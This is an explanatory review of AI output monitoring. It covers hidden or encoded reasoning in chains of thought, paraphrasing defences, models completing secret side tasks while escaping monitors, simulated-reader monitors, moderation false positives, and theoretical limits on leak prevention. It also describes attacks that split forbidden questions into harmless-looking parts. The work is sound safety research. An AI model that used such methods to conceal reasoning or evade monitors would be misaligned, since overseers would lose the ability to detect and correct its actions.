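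A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing can be misleading too, because the paraphraser may remove useful reasoning along with any hidden code. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), one model learned maths from another's outputs and also picked up its preference for a particular animal. The model's maths accuracy was 77% after training on the original outputs, 73% when researchers paraphrased them in chunks, and 53% when they paraphrased each output in one pass, which also shortened the text. Both methods made the animal preference much weaker, but maths accuracy probably fell because paraphrasing overwrote ordinary reasoning techniques.

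Roger gives a rough way to decide how large a gap should cause concern. If paraphrasing destroys a share $s$ of the hidden content, the benefit of that content is at most about

$$B = \frac{G}{s}$$

where $G$ is the gap between the two copies. Roger thought that $s$ was at least 20%, so the benefit was at most five times the gap, or about 7 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Having a reasoning trace at all improved accuracy by more than 50 points, so hidden content could account for only a small part of this. A gap of 5 points would be much more worrying, because the limit would then be 25 points. But the 20% is an informed guess based on reading the paraphrases, and the calculation assumes that each bit of reasoning is about equally useful.

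In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that encoded reasoning was again likely absent, but that the model might still not always write down what a monitor needs to know. When the model performed a secret side task, its reasoning tended to stay on the main task. The model escaped detection in about 4–5% of attempts, the highest rate of any model in that comparison. This figure isn't comparable with the 18% for Opus 4.6 above, because Anthropic had since switched to a stronger monitor.

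Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) has a section on how well the model can control what its reasoning text contains, but no separate section on encoded reasoning. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling its reasoning text and at completing secret side tasks. Anthropic considers this "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor".

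### A paraphraser that makes hidden content readable

A paraphraser that destroys a code also destroys the evidence of what the code concealed. Anwar and colleagues instead tried to train one that would translate the code into ordinary language. They used the coin-puzzle model that had two substitutes for each side of the coin. Its trace improved its own performance by 52 percentage points, but improved the performance of a model without the code by only about 4.

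A paraphraser could close this 48-point steganographic gap either by making the trace useless to the model that wrote it, so that both models gain 4 points, or by making it readable to everyone, so that both gain 52. To encourage the second outcome, Anwar and colleagues trained a small language model as a paraphraser, rewarding it for reducing the gap and penalising it whenever its rewrite changed the original model's answer. They trained another paraphraser similarly, but without the reward for reducing the gap.

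Only the paraphraser with that reward greatly increased what the model without the code could learn from the trace. It nearly eliminated the gap, and the original model could still use the rewritten trace as well as before. A monitor could then judge the rewritten trace by what an ordinary reader could infer from it.

This was a favourable test, because the code had four words and the auditors knew which question the trace was meant to answer. With a real model, they would have to guess what the hidden content was for. If they trained the paraphraser on the wrong question, it would not be trained to translate the content that mattered.

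### Hiding a message is easier than hiding reasoning

These defences matter mainly if models can reason in hidden form. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compares three abilities: hiding a message the model already has, reasoning in an undisguised code, and hidden reasoning, in which the model works through one problem inside text that appears to be about another.

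In each test of hidden reasoning, a model had to give an ordinary answer to one question while secretly tracking the steps of a second task. In one such task, a shell game, the model had to follow a ball hidden under one of five cups through a series of moves. The researchers turned off the model's normal reasoning trace, so it could record intermediate results only in its visible answer. Another model rated how suspicious that answer looked. In the message-hiding test, the prompt supplied the values and the model only had to conceal them.

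With instructions and a few examples, several leading models accurately hid values they were given without looking suspicious. Almost none could do the same when they had to calculate the values themselves. Models typically got the first few steps right and then did no better than chance, probably because they had worked out those steps internally and were only hiding the results. No model tracked the ball better with hidden reasoning than when it answered immediately.

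Schulz and colleagues then trained models to hide messages and reasoning. A model rewarded for success on a simpler task with two possible states learned to hide messages and to reason in an obvious code almost perfectly, but its hidden reasoning levelled off at 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Training on correct examples worked better. Models learned to hide messages in all 11 combinations of model and task that the researchers tried. They learned hidden reasoning in only six, and hidden reasoning took 2.4 to 20 times as much training.

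Schulz and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning is difficult because, at each step, the model must read its last hidden result, calculate the next one and conceal it, all while continuing the ordinary text. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the one exception they found. When the ordinary question was a repetitive packing puzzle that left many choices arbitrary, models learned hidden reasoning with every teaching method. With only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 got 92% of the secret answers right, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. The other eight models given the same prompts failed.

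The researchers also checked whether the successful models used their hidden notes. When they changed one recorded value, most models carried the error into later steps and the others lost track altogether. None recovered the correct sequence after the first three or four steps.

These results are mostly reassuring, because the researchers explicitly taught the behaviour and used tasks much simpler than planning a serious act of sabotage. But they gave the leading models only prompts, and used the stronger methods mainly on smaller models. In settings where only some models succeeded at the packing puzzle, the more capable ones did. AI agents also make many arbitrary choices in their work, such as variable names in a program, and Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors pay particular attention to these.

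Nobody has yet observed this kind of hidden reasoning in a model released by a company. Schulz and colleagues offer three possible reasons: training puts little direct pressure on models to hide their reasoning, models have too little control over their reasoning text, or hiding reasoning is hard to learn. Their experiments support the third. The second may already apply less to Claude Mythos 5.1, which controls its reasoning text well.

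## Can today's models predict what a reader will infer?

A monitor that applies the inference standard has to predict what a particular reader will conclude from a text, even when the text is in plain language. It can prompt a language model either to reason about the reader or to role-play as the reader.

Suppose Tom's sister is planning a surprise trip to Lisbon for him. Tom asks her assistant program what to pack, and it answers, "Comfortable shoes for steep streets, and something smart for an evening of fado." Fado is a style of Portuguese song. A monitor could give a model a description of Tom and prompt it to judge whether he could work out the destination from this message. The defenders that estimated what a questioner already knew worked this way.

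Alternatively, a model could play Tom and estimate where he is going, before and after reading the message. Belief misalignment is a measure that tracks a simulated listener's beliefs in much the same way. If the simulated Tom gives Lisbon a probability of 10% before and 90% after (these figures are invented), the impermissible information leakage is about 1.98 nats. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 nats would block the message.

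Either method fails if the model is wrong about what Tom knows. If he has never heard of fado and doesn't look it up, his estimate might rise only to 15%. The leakage would then be 0.06 nats, and blocking the message would be a false positive. The opposite error occurs if the assistant writes, "You'll be staying on your aunt's old street." Tom knows at once where he is going, but a monitor that has no information about his aunt would pass the message.

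### Understanding what people imply

Language models often draw the same inferences as people, but they are worse at acting on their doubts. Bila and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on building instructions from two speakers. A builder can safely use context to complete Pragmatic Pia's incomplete instructions, but Literal Lisa's often mislead. The models completed Pia's instructions in the natural way 89–98% of the time. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. GPT-5.1's average rating was 0.6 points lower for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's, while Gemini's was 0.28 points lower and Claude's only 0.1.

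In another version, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a clarifying question deducted 5. Asking and then building correctly would therefore earn 5 points. Guessing would earn almost 10 with Pia, but it would lose an average of 3.3 with Lisa if the natural inference failed for eight of her twelve incomplete instructions. The best policy was to ask Lisa for clarification and guess with Pia. GPT-5.1 asked them almost no questions. Gemini asked each of them about 12, and Claude asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5. In an earlier experiment, people who asked any questions did so for 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's, even though nobody answered their questions.

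It may help to give a language model only part of the job. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, built programs in which a language model generates things a speaker might have meant or might have said instead. Further model calls evaluate these proposals, and fixed rules combine the evaluations. The models produced suitable alternatives and good intuitive judgements, but were less reliable at judging theoretical properties. A monitor could likewise use a model to list possible inferences, but it would need other evidence about which ones readers draw.

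In tests on ordinary conversation, models miss some of these inferences. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, collected 271 remarks with an implied meaning. For example, someone who offers help and hears "I think C was looking for someone to do X" can infer that they could help C. On short invented exchanges like this one, people recognised 91% of the implied meanings and the best model, GPT-5.4 with reasoning, recognised 81%. On 50 examples from real telephone conversations, people recognised 78%, the best model recognised 60%, and all the other leading models did worse than chance.

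The comparison is inexact because the human figures come from averaged ratings, while the models had to choose between true and false. Success on stock examples can also be misleading. Two models scored 100% on whether "some" implies "not all" without seeing the sentence in question.

Models also find implications that people don't. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) gave 12 models questions whose implied meaning depends on the situation. In one, a confident older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." On 400 hard examples, the models scored 45–67% and people averaged 88%. Arai and Ren selected many of these examples because models and people disagreed about them, so the gap is larger than in ordinary conversation.

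Prompts that discouraged unsupported conclusions, or that took the model through the context step by step, raised the smallest model's accuracy on the full dataset from 41% to as much as 73%. They made little difference to larger models.

### Keeping track of what someone else knows

To test whether children understand other people's beliefs, psychologists tell them a story in which somebody moves an object while its owner is away, then ask where the owner will look for it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 did as well as people on such stories but sometimes failed on reworded versions.

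Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solves these problems with a general mechanism for detecting when a representation no longer matches the world. The same mechanism handles questions about outdated photographs. A monitor doesn't need a special faculty for understanding minds, but it has to use what it works out about the reader when judging an output.

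Small models can fail badly at predicting what a reader will infer. The *SimpleToM* test (2024) has separate questions about what a character knows and what the character will do. Its stories leave some facts unstated, such as that nobody can see through a can of Pringles. A model might correctly say that a shopper doesn't know the crisps inside are mouldy, then predict that she will complain about them. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B was right about what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. A monitor that reasons about a reader should therefore write down what the reader knows and consult those notes when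 it gives its verdict.

Stronger models do much better, though they still have trouble accounting for what someone else doesn't know. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) had two players, both run by language models, try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose a gardener and a chef can choose "spade", "saucepan", "basil" or "Monday". The gardener knows both jobs, the chef knows only their own, and both know this. The gardener should pick "saucepan", because the chef has no reason to choose "spade".

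Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always made the expected choice in games like this, while most of the 14 models did so only 20–30% of the time. When neither player knew the other's job, the sensible choice was the unrelated word, like "Monday" here. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled to make that choice unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. The study had no human players for comparison.

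In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared models with 251 people in two games that reward predicting an opponent. GPT-5 matched people in one game and beat them in the other. In the game where it matched them, three older models did worse than people but improved when told to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. However, DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were worse, so their higher scores don't show that they understood the opponent better.

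### When the monitor knows more than the reader

A model playing a character may have information in its input that the character doesn't know. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models can ignore such information. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. The character listening to them knows no Spanish, but when a companion asks what they said, the model playing that character still mentions the mirror. Zhang wrote two versions of each scene with different hidden facts, so that lucky guesses would cancel out.

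Eleven open models used speech that the character couldn't understand, and did so 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. For speech the character couldn't hear, the gap was 72 points. Most of these models could correctly state what the character had perceived. Newer proprietary models did far better, and the gap was at most 1 point for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. But good results sometimes depended on the prompt's format. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap rose from 0 to 21 points when Zhang changed the prompt's layout and wording.

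If the simulated Tom knew the plans, the monitor could make two kinds of error. It might block a harmless message because he recognised hints that the real Tom would miss. It might also pass even "You're going to Lisbon", because he would have answered "Lisbon" before reading anything and the message would appear to add nothing.

An honesty monitor can make a related mistake. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) describes models that, when asked whether a user believes a claim, check whether the claim is true instead. A monitor that did this would report the condition of the roof instead of what the buyer believes about it.

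The best remedy Zhang tested was to edit the scene before the model saw it, removing whatever the character couldn't perceive and keeping what the character could still observe, such as the fact that somebody put something away. This cut the open models' average use of hidden information from 60.7 points to zero, with no loss of permitted information. Asking models to filter the scene themselves worked less well, because they often removed things the character was allowed to know. A monitor with an accurate record of the messages the real reader has received could give its simulated reader only those messages.

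### Knowledge that a prompt can't remove

Withholding context from a model, such as travel plans, doesn't remove its background knowledge, such as what fado is. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, measured this problem with reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils had taken. One half of the pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly and the other half 66.1%. Models told to answer like a typical ten- or eleven-year-old scored 96–99%.

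Balog and Bakken then limited the models' memory by having them note at most four facts from a text and answer from those notes alone. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the difference between the simulated and real pupils' average scores fell from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1. But the simulated pupils tended to get different questions wrong from the real ones. Question difficulty had a correlation of 0.895 between two halves of the real pupils, but only 0.304 between simulated and real pupils. Random guessing reached 0.409, probably because it succeeds more often on true-or-false questions than on those with several boxes to tick. A monitor would have the same problem if its simulated reader drew about the right number of inferences but not the ones a real reader would draw.

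More capable models didn't simulate the pupils better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) describes a similar trend in research on reading. As models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become less useful for explaining how people read, because they now predict words much better than people do.

Some researchers try to control what a simulated person knows. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing knowledge from a model by further training made its answers more like a beginner's than prompting did. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) proposes a supervisor model that estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know each fact, so that the simulated person could use the fact with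 that probability. This would suit the example of Tom and fado, but the researchers were still exploring the idea.

### Testing simulated readers against people

In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) compared simulated and human readers before and after they read about science. Thirty undergraduates answered six questions on each topic, then answered them again after reading a news article, an abstract or a social media thread. The researchers then improved a simulated reader in steps. Each row of the table adds one feature to the version above it.

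| Simulated reader | Average error in share of correct answers (points) | Correlation with people's learning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 61.1 | −0.06 |
| Plays a mixture of personas | 60.1 | −0.04 |
| Answers from short notes | 52.6 | 0.07 |
| Can answer "I do not know" | 39.5 | 0.27 |
| Gives a probability for each option | 32.9 | 0.26 |

Having the model play several characters hardly helped, probably because the same model supplied the knowledge for all of them. Letting the simulated reader answer "I don't know" helped much more. But even the final version poorly predicted how much people learned about a particular topic, which limits its use for a monitor that has to judge particular outputs.

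The simulation also underestimated how much readers learn. In a later test of two article generators, human readers closed 72–78% of the gap between their first score and a perfect one, while simulated readers closed only 33–38%. The simulation ranked the two generators correctly, so it may be more useful for comparing systems than for deciding whether to block a message.

Limiting a simulated reader's knowledge makes false positives less likely, but the monitor becomes more likely to miss what an expert would notice. A monitor that guards a secret could instead simulate several readers with different knowledge, including the most expert person likely to see the text. These readers should run on different models, because one model can find twice as many leaks as another, as one did in the research agents' web queries. Even a large panel of models would lack information about where Tom's aunt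 lived, so the monitor would need to get it from Tom's records or his sister.

Developers should also check the panel against people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes studies in which people try to tell simulated answers from human ones, but a simulated reader can sound convincing and still draw the wrong conclusion. It is better to compare the simulated reader's conclusions with those of real readers, and to use a second group of real readers to see how much people differ, as Balog and Bakken did with their pupils. For the packing advice, developers could show the message to people who know as little about Portugal as Tom does and count how many name Lisbon.

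## What does judging by inference cost, and what can it never guarantee?

Suppose a company's AI assistant drafts emails, and an output monitor has to keep an unannounced product, Heron, secret until its launch in March. A literal monitor blocks any draft that contains the word "Heron", while an inference monitor blocks any draft that could help a competitor work out the plan. The inference monitor blocks an email telling a supplier that the engineers can't take leave in March. The employee who requested the email never mentioned the product, and she can't easily tell what was wrong with it.

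### The case for literal rules

A literal monitor can search for a word with almost no computation, while an inference monitor may have to run a language model for each reader it simulates. Some uses of context now add little computation. Anthropic's probe system, for example, classifies answers together with their conversations for about 1% extra computation. But that system detects harmful exchanges and doesn't estimate what a particular competitor already knows.

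A word list is also predictable, because it always gives the same draft the same verdict. By contrast, *xList-Hate* (2026), which proposes a checklist for detecting hate speech, notes that different language models often disagree sharply about the same content. But the list is predictable only because it is crude, and it would block an email about a heron in the park while passing one about "the bird project".

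People also disagree about rules on wording when those rules require judgement. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, had five people label 200 texts under three separate rules. Any two labellers agreed 70% of the time on whether the wording was offensive, leaving aside mild, joking or quoted uses, 71% on whether the author had a harmful aim, and 83% on whether the text contained usable details for causing harm. The sample deliberately included many hard cases, so agreement on ordinary texts may be higher. Still, the labellers applied the rule about wording no more consistently than the rule about intent.

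Literal verdicts are easy to audit and contest. If the monitor blocks the email about the park, the employee can point to the word and explain that it refers to a bird. People could contest an inference monitor's verdicts in a similar way if it recorded the type of reader it used, what that reader was assumed to know, the question it was protecting and the threshold it applied. The employee could then object that no competitor knows what her team is building.

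A written policy helps only if the monitor follows it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on slurs that the targeted groups sometimes use among themselves with pride or affection. They could change the verdicts only of systems that took their policy from the prompt, and the changes weren't always improvements. Zhang, Peng and Loftin looked at conversations where the rule about intent and the rule about usable details required opposite verdicts. GPT-5.2 got both verdicts right in 17% of these cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 6%. The correct verdicts came from a formula applied to another model's scores, but they matched the human majority 84% of the time for intent and 98% for usable details.

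The last argument for literal rules is about fairness. The employee can't know everything a competitor has discovered, so it seems wrong to hold her responsible for what the competitor might conclude. A monitor could stop the disclosure without blaming her by suggesting a vaguer email and recording no violation. But then the supplier might not learn when the engineers are away, which it needs to know. The cautious defenders in Patil and colleagues' study also blocked many harmless requests.

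### When harmful outputs are rare

Even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms when almost every output is harmless. If $h$ is the share of outputs that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the monitor catches, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of its flags that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rh}{rh + f(1-h)}$$

The table applies this formula to a million outputs, 100 of them harmful. All the figures are invented.

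| | Literal monitor | Inference monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful outputs caught | 60% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Harmful outputs caught | 60 | 90 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 500 | 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 10.7% | 1.8% |

The inference monitor catches 30 more harmful outputs and raises 4,500 more false alarms, or 150 for each extra catch. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the extra catches keep weapons instructions from getting out and each false alarm takes a reviewer one minute, but not if the monitor screens for rude remarks and every flag deletes an answer.

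The result depends heavily on the rates. To match the literal monitor's precision, the inference monitor would need a false-positive rate of 0.075%. Such a low rate is possible for a narrow category of harm, since Anthropic's systems that judge whole exchanges flagged or refused no more than 0.05% of real traffic. Other monitors have much higher rates. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes HERALD, a classifier that follows a prompt through a model's layers and wrongly flags fewer than 1.5% of benign prompts on average. It flagged none of the benign coding and school mathematics prompts, but 3–6% of those in Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. At a rate of 1.5%, a monitor would raise about 15,000 false alarms per million outputs, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct even if it caught all 100 harmful outputs.

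A company can improve precision by using the inference monitor only where harm is more common. If 10,000 of the million outputs were harmful, about 65% of the hypothetical inference monitor's flags would be correct. A first check that takes little compute could select such a group, but the inference monitor would not review any harmful outputs that the first check missed.

Accuracy is a misleading score when harm is rare. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-4o classified 133 social media posts and was right about 97.7% of them. It caught only one of the three hateful posts and wrongly flagged a satirical post that mocked Islamophobic reasoning, so a monitor that never flagged anything would have had the same accuracy.

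### Do monitors read too much into a text?

Language models sometimes mistake harmless text for hostile text. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o comments that people had judged harmless. About half of the comments it wrongly labeled toxic contained no offensive words. Offensive words made a mistake more likely, but most harmless comments don't contain any. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, labeled the comment "Yes you are." toxic when given only that comment.

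To see what the models were adding to the text, Wang and colleagues prompted them to describe an imagined author and situation for each comment. These scenes involved debates, conspiracy theories and politics more often for wrongly flagged comments than for correctly judged ones. Putting a topic in front of a comment also changed how often the models flagged it, which suggests that such associations affect the verdict. But the imagined scenes don't reliably show how a model reached its verdict. When asked directly for reasons, the models gave vague, formulaic answers that would be little use to someone contesting a decision.

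More recent studies have found similar mistakes. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a MiniMax model misclassified 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations mentioned the quotation, but the model still penalised the quoted words. Arai and Ren describe a parent who ignored a child's request for louder music and now asks sheepishly, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request for less noise, but a model chose the interpretation that the parent was apologising for not considering the child's love of music.

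But many false positives come from inferring too little from a text. Chance and Chang tested systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, which members of the targeted groups had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. A monitor called WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, as a word list would have. Its developers designed it for conversations with AI models, so social media posts were a hard test. But the other systems also did poorly. Their agreement with the human labels was at most 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

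Chance and Chang also added a sentence to the policy of another monitor, ShieldGemma, saying that reclaimed language was allowed. Its average violation estimate fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It therefore wrongly flagged fewer posts but became more likely to miss real abuse. Part of the difficulty is that the annotators had to assume the author belonged to the targeted group, while a monitor given only the post has no information about who wrote it.

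Monitors that rely on literal cues also miss harm. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services relied too much on words for social groups. They flagged innocent posts that contained such words and had trouble detecting hateful posts that didn't. Models that can interpret context still miss implied hate. In *AHA-Memes* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly read the images and dialect in Arabic memes but mistook some implicit sectarian and misogynistic attacks for humour.

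An inference monitor can miss harm in one kind of text and flag too much in another, so a company can't assume that tests on one kind will predict its mistakes on another. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to judge only the author's intent, GPT-5.2 caught 33% of the harmful comments from news sites and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 25%. On conversations with chatbots, GPT-5.2 flagged too much, while Gemini still missed most of the harmful cases.

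Models can also separate hidden meanings from innocent ones quite well when they know what to look for. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) tested GPT-4 on dog whistles, expressions that sound ordinary to most people but carry a hostile meaning for some. When the researchers combined several of GPT-4's answers to the same question, 96.2% of the uses it labelled as coded were coded. That figure would fall in ordinary traffic, where innocent uses of the same words may be far more common.

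### Why no useful release is safe from every reader

Better models could reduce these errors, but they couldn't make an informative text safe from every possible reader. A similar limit applies to databases. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a published database should reveal nothing about a person that a reader couldn't learn without it. Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet this standard.

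Her example assumes that a person's exact height is a secret. A database publishes the average height of women of different nationalities, and a reader already knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If the published average is 5 feet 6 inches, the reader can work out that Gross is 5 feet 4 inches. Neither fact alone reveals her height. Removing her from the database wouldn't prevent this, and she may never have been in it.

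The general proof constructs a hint that works like the height comparison. A useful release must tell readers something they couldn't have predicted. Someone who knows the data can turn those unpredictable answers into a random-looking key, $r$, that is as long as the secret, $y$. They then give the reader the hint

$$z = y \oplus r$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means flipping each digit of the secret where the key has a 1. If the secret is 1011 and the key is 0110, the hint is 1101. The hint alone looks random and reveals nothing about the secret. But a reader who sees the release can work out the key and flip the same digits back to recover 1011.

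Adding noise to the release doesn't prevent this, provided it stays accurate enough to be useful. Dwork uses a technique that extracts the same key from two slightly different versions of the answers. Her theorem says that a reader with both the hint and the release is more likely to obtain a secret than someone with the hint alone, by at least

$$\Delta = 1 - (\gamma + \mu + \varepsilon)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the chance that the database has no suitable secret, $\mu$ is an upper bound on the chance of finding a secret without the hint, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the key is from perfectly random. If each is 1%, the gap is at least 97 percentage points.

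The same trick works on a single answer from an assistant. A colleague who knows that a secret merger is going ahead and that the city museum is open on Mondays might tell a reader that the merger is on if the museum is open on Mondays and off if it is closed. If the reader thinks the museum is equally likely to be open or closed, this hint alone reveals nothing about the merger. The reader then asks a chatbot for the museum's opening hours, and the truthful answer reveals that the merger is going ahead. A monitor could prevent every such disclosure only by blocking every answer that told a reader something new.

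Encryption avoids the problem because the intended recipient has a key and an eavesdropper doesn't, whereas a legitimate analyst and an attacker read the same release of a public database. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, call the reader in the proof "arguably contrived" and warn against giving up on limiting disclosure. The museum example is open to the same objection, because the colleague could have told the reader about the merger directly.

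### Asking what the release adds

Dwork's alternative, differential privacy, compares what would happen with and without one person's data. A randomised procedure $K$ has $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if, for any two databases $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ by one person's record and any set of outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[K(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[K(D_2) \in S]$$

The designer chooses this $\varepsilon$ as a privacy limit. If it is 0.1, adding someone's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105. If an insurer consulting the database would have a 10% chance of rejecting Gross without her record, including it could raise that chance to at most about 11.1%.

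A reader with the hint about Lithuanian women can still work out her height from the average, which hardly depends on whether she took part. Differential privacy guarantees her only that contributing her data makes little difference. The guarantee is weaker for groups because the limits for each person add up. For ten people together, the factor in this example could be as high as $e^{1}$, or about 2.7.

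A monitor could apply the idea by checking whether the assistant would have written the same thing without access to the secret. The museum's opening hours don't depend on the merger, so the answer about them passes. The email about leave in March fails, because without the launch there would be no ban on leave. The monitor can use this test without estimating what every competitor knows.

However, differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure, so it can't certify a single email. An assistant also often has to use private information to do its job, and then its answer should depend on that information. The comparison offers little help with dangerous general knowledge, such as how to make a poison, because that knowledge isn't in anyone's personal record.

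### A leakage limit and its price

Glukhov and colleagues propose a limit that does cover dangerous knowledge. It caps impermissible information leakage, which measures how much an output raises a reader's confidence in a forbidden answer. A company chooses a set of prior beliefs that readers might hold and a number of questions, $k$. The expected leakage must then stay below the limit for all prior beliefs in the set and every possible choice of $k$ questions.

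Checking every combination of questions would be impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues show how to build the guarantee from single answers. If each answer separately meets a limit $L$, the total leakage from $k$ answers is at most

$$kL + D$$

where $D$ accounts for dependence between the answers and is zero under certain conditions, such as when the model's answers are deterministic. With a limit of 0.2 per answer and $D = 0$, five answers can leak at most 1 in total.

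Their method for meeting the limit is to refuse at random. The system returns the model's answer with probability $t$ and otherwise returns something that reveals nothing, such as an empty reply. If $W$ is the largest expected leakage from any one answer, the system can set

$$t = \min\left(\frac{L}{W},\ 1\right)$$

If the worst-case leakage is 2 and the limit is 0.2, $t$ is 0.1, so the system may give only one answer in ten. This keeps the average leakage to at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, but the average usefulness falls to a tenth. If the limit of 0.2 had to cover ten answers in total, each would have a limit of 0.02, and the system could give only one answer in a hundred.

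The worst case covers every question a user could ask, so even a request for a pasta recipe would fail nine times out of ten. A company could exempt recipes, but it would then need a reliable way to decide which questions are safe, and the method was supposed to avoid that problem.

The limit also applies only to an average. One in ten dangerous questions gets a complete answer, and the rest get none. Someone who asked the same question in ten separate sessions would have a 65% chance of getting the answer at least once. The guarantee for ten interactions allows for this because its limit is ten times as high.

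Glukhov and colleagues also prove that no other mechanism can avoid the trade-off entirely. An answer can be very useful and still meet the limit if it is about something other than the forbidden knowledge, or if it makes the reader more confident of something permissible. The trade-off is therefore hardest to avoid for someone like a doctor treating a poisoning, who may need much the same facts as a poisoner.

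### How bad is the worst reader?

The calculation depends on which readers the company includes. The table covers the case where an answer makes the reader certain of a forbidden fact and the limit is 0.2 nats.

| Reader's belief before | Leakage (nats) | Share of answers the system may give |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 29% |
| 13.5% | 2.00 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 3% |

The worst reader is the one who is most doubtful at first but understands the answer completely. If every reader initially gives the truth a 90% chance, the system may give all its answers, but including a single reader who gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance cuts the share of answers it may give to 3%.

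Readers with contrived hints cause a bigger problem. In the museum example, an answer about opening hours takes the person from 50% to certainty about the merger, a leakage of 0.69 nats. If the company allows for every possible hint, almost any informative answer becomes dangerous. It therefore has to exclude some possible readers, much as privacy law covers only means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use.

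A good argument for keeping the set fairly broad is that a public chatbot has many users, and attackers can try different approaches until one works. Glukhov and colleagues had small language models break forbidden biology and chemistry questions into harmless-looking parts and send them to a larger model. The average leakage per attack ranged from 0.38 to 0.95, depending on the attacking model and the subject. These figures are well below the worst case of 2 used above, but the attacking models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might extract more.

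Average test results can't guarantee safety, because the next attacker may be better than those tested. But a limit that accounts for every imaginable reader could make the system useless. A company could instead set its limit using the strongest realistic attackers it can test, and accept that this provides evidence of safety rather than proof.

### What no monitor can decide

Choosing a realistic reader doesn't remove every obstacle. In *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) develop an argument they first published in 2023 about monitors that judge meaning. It relies partly on Rice's theorem, a 1950s result. Under this theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

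A monitor can't correctly classify every program that an AI model might write. Someone could take a harmless calculation and add an instruction to delete a user's files once it finishes. To tell whether this program would ever delete the files, the monitor would have to determine whether the calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this.

The theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A monitor could still recognise most malicious programs, or block every program it can't prove safe. The second policy could be secure, but it would block some harmless programs. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may not be able to find the undecidable cases reliably, so requiring a correct verdict on all of them may be too cautious.

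Their other argument concerns text that a user can decode and the monitor can't. For any permitted text, such as a soup recipe, and any forbidden one, such as bomb instructions, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. If a model can follow any coding instructions and the user might know any code, the recipe could be the bomb instructions in disguise, so a monitor that judges meaning would have to forbid it. The same reasoning applies to every other text, so the monitor must block everything unless it considers nothing forbidden.

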